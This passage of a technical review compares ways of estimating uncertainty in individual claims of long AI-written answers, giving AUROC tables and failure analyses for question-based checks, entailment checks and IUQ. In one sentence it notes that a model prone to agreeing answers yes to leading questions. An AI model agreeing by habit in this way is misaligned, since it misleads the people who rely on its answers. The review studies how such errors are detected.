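| Semantic entropy of answers to a question | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
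| Verbalized confidence | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.63 |

Asking questions worked poorly: on biographies, the best of five ways of comparing the answers reached only 0.62 to 0.65, and on science and geography most results were barely better than guessing. Checking entailment against whole responses did far better on every model and took fewer extra model calls. With about 25 claims per response, it needed 11 per biography, compared with roughly 176 for the questions.

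Taking more samples wouldn't make whole-response checks as accurate on long text as they are on short answers. Increasing the number of sampled responses from one to three raised the AUROC of these checks by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five typically added less than 0.01.

### Why a simple claim can make a poor question

Bouchard and colleagues explain the poor results with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The obvious question to ask the model is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model can give a different correct answer each time, which makes the true claim look doubtful. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one. But that last question gives the answer away, so a model that tends to agree will answer yes every time.

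The difficulty comes from splitting sentences too finely. The biography's full sentence listed all five professions, so the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. On biographies, questions about whole sentences worked better than questions about claims for all five models, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69. But each sentence got two questions and each claim only one, which may explain some of the advantage, since extra questions also helped in the tests by Bakman and colleagues. On science and geography, questions about sentences worked better for only two models.

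Larger claims may also help explain the better result in 2024. Farquhar and colleagues extracted about seven claims per biography, compared with roughly 25 per response in the larger study, so each of their claims contained more detail to base a question on.

Badly written questions would also be a problem for Bakman and colleagues, whose prompt for writing questions includes worked examples with both faults. One example turns a claim about the causes of the Great Depression into "Did stock market speculation contribute to the Great Depression?", which contains the answer. Another turns a claim about Abraham Lincoln and the Civil War into a question about Lincoln's most significant contribution, which "ending slavery" would answer equally well.

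But ambiguous questions may not fully explain the poor performance. The formula that Bouchard and colleagues give compares the new answers only with one another, not with the claim. Suppose a biography wrongly says that an athlete played baseball, but the model answers "football" all six times when asked directly. The answers all agree, so the false claim gets full confidence. Such cases occur, since the UNCLE experiments found that models get some facts wrong in long answers that they get right in short ones. Comparing each answer with the claim as well would show how much of the poor performance comes from omitting that comparison.

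### Combining samples with questions

Fan and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in IUQ. They sampled five responses per subject and measured the share that supported each claim. The model then answered up to three questions about each claim without seeing the biography, answering each question three times. It also estimated how much these answers contradicted that claim and earlier ones. A contradiction lowers confidence in the claim and, by smaller and smaller amounts, in the claims that follow.

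The table gives AUROC for 50 people and 50 well-documented LongFact topics, using the support from other responses alone and then the full method.

| Model | Biographies: support alone | Biographies: IUQ | LongFact: support alone | LongFact: IUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.732 | 0.748 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.819 | 0.847 | 0.736 | 0.749 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.722 |
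| Qwen2 72B | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.733 | 0.743 |
| Average | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.740 |

IUQ is more accurate for every model than support from the other sampled responses alone, but most of its accuracy still comes from that support. The questions add 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on LongFact. The method uses about 47% more tokens than an earlier one that links claims and responses in a graph.

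The published formula calculates a claim's uncertainty by multiplying its support by the weight of the contradictions. A claim that no sampled response supported would therefore wrongly get an uncertainty of zero, the lowest possible. The program that produced these results presumably uses a different calculation.

Fan and colleagues argue that models invent later details to fit earlier ones, so contradictions with earlier claims should matter most. To test this, they compared the answers with later claims instead. Average AUROC on biographies fell from 0.864 to 0.846, which they take as support. But the original version also compares the answers with the claim itself, which the altered version leaves out, so the drop may simply show that an answer should be compared with the claim it is meant to test. Another of their experiments suggests that earlier claims matter little to the score. On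 four models, lowering confidence in the claims that follow a contradiction raised average AUROC on biographies only from 0.849 to 0.856.

One example shows how asking questions can help. Rory Byrne designs racing cars, but Llama 3.3 wrote a biography that described him as an Irish architect, and three of the five sampled responses supported that profession. When asked directly for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. All three answers are wrong, but their disagreement reveals uncertainty that the biographies only partly showed.

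### Causes that splitting removes

Bouchard and colleagues' results offer a fairly direct test of whether mixing true and false claims in a sentence matters, because they applied the same entailment check to sentences and claims from the same responses. On biographies, average AUROC was 0.69 for sentences and 0.77 for claims. On science and geography, it was 0.62 for sentences and 0.69 for claims. Separating true claims from false ones seems to help, though the comparison is imperfect because only the claims exclude subjective statements.

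With claim-level scores, a text can also be edited instead of withheld. When Bouchard and colleagues kept only the more confident half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

When the scored answer is only a few words long, its uncertainty is no longer diluted over hundreds of tokens, and semantic entropy no longer has to group entire biographies. But checking a claim against whole responses still depends on which facts those responses happen to include. If a model can state 40 facts about a painter and includes a random 30 in each biography, a true claim will appear in 75% of the other samples. If it can state 120, the same claim will appear in only 25% and will be scored as more doubtful because the model has more facts to choose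 from.

In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the entailment check lost about 30% of its margin over guessing when the subject changed from biographies to science and geography, and semantic entropy of the answers to questions lost about half. Omitted facts therefore can't be the main reason those subjects were harder. Questions ask for each fact directly, so they should have had an advantage on well-documented subjects if omissions were the main problem.

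### Causes that remain

Asking about a claim in a new session should remove the influence of the model's earlier text, but the question itself can reintroduce an earlier mistake. In an example from Bakman and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote that the actor Andrew Shue starred in the film *Mallrats* alongside Jason Lee. Shue wasn't in the film, but Lee was. The question "Who starred alongside Andrew Shue in *Mallrats*?" repeats the mistake, and a model may consistently answer "Jason Lee", which makes the false claim look well supported. Scores computed from a claim's original tokens are still influenced by the earlier text, because the model generated those tokens after its earlier mistakes.

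Splitting a text into claims doesn't remove the effect of rare subjects either. All three studies that tested biographies alongside other topics found that claim-level scores did better on the biographies. IUQ averaged 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on the other topics. This gap would be expected if the pooled AUROC partly reflects differences in fame, since many of the people were obscure and the LongFact topics were mostly well known. Farquhar and colleagues limited this effect by choosing people who were all fairly obscure, but none of these studies reports an AUROC that compares only claims from the same text.

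No version of the method that relies on disagreement detects errors that the model repeats consistently. For example, a model asked directly for the sport of the footballer Masahito Noto answered "baseball" every time. Questions helped with Rory Byrne only because the model's answers to them differed.

### Errors that splitting introduces

A claim can lose necessary context when a program extracts it from a text. "He won it again in 1994" is useless without the names of the person and the prize. Two of the researchers in Bouchard and colleagues' study checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response, 13 lacked context they needed, and the program had missed three others. These faults affected about 4% of claims, too few to explain most of the remaining gap. However, the responses were short, and a report of several pages has more references to earlier text that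 a program could lose.

The check also wouldn't catch a claim that is complete but depends on another mistake. As with the Iggy Azalea biography, splitting turned one mistake, Shue's supposed role in *Mallrats*, into three false claims, so a test penalizes a method three times for missing it.

Every extra step that relies on a model can add errors. In the Rory Byrne example, the model scored the answer "He is an architect" as a 50% contradiction of the claim that Byrne was an architect. This error happened to lower confidence in a false claim, but the same error on a true claim would have made that claim look doubtful.
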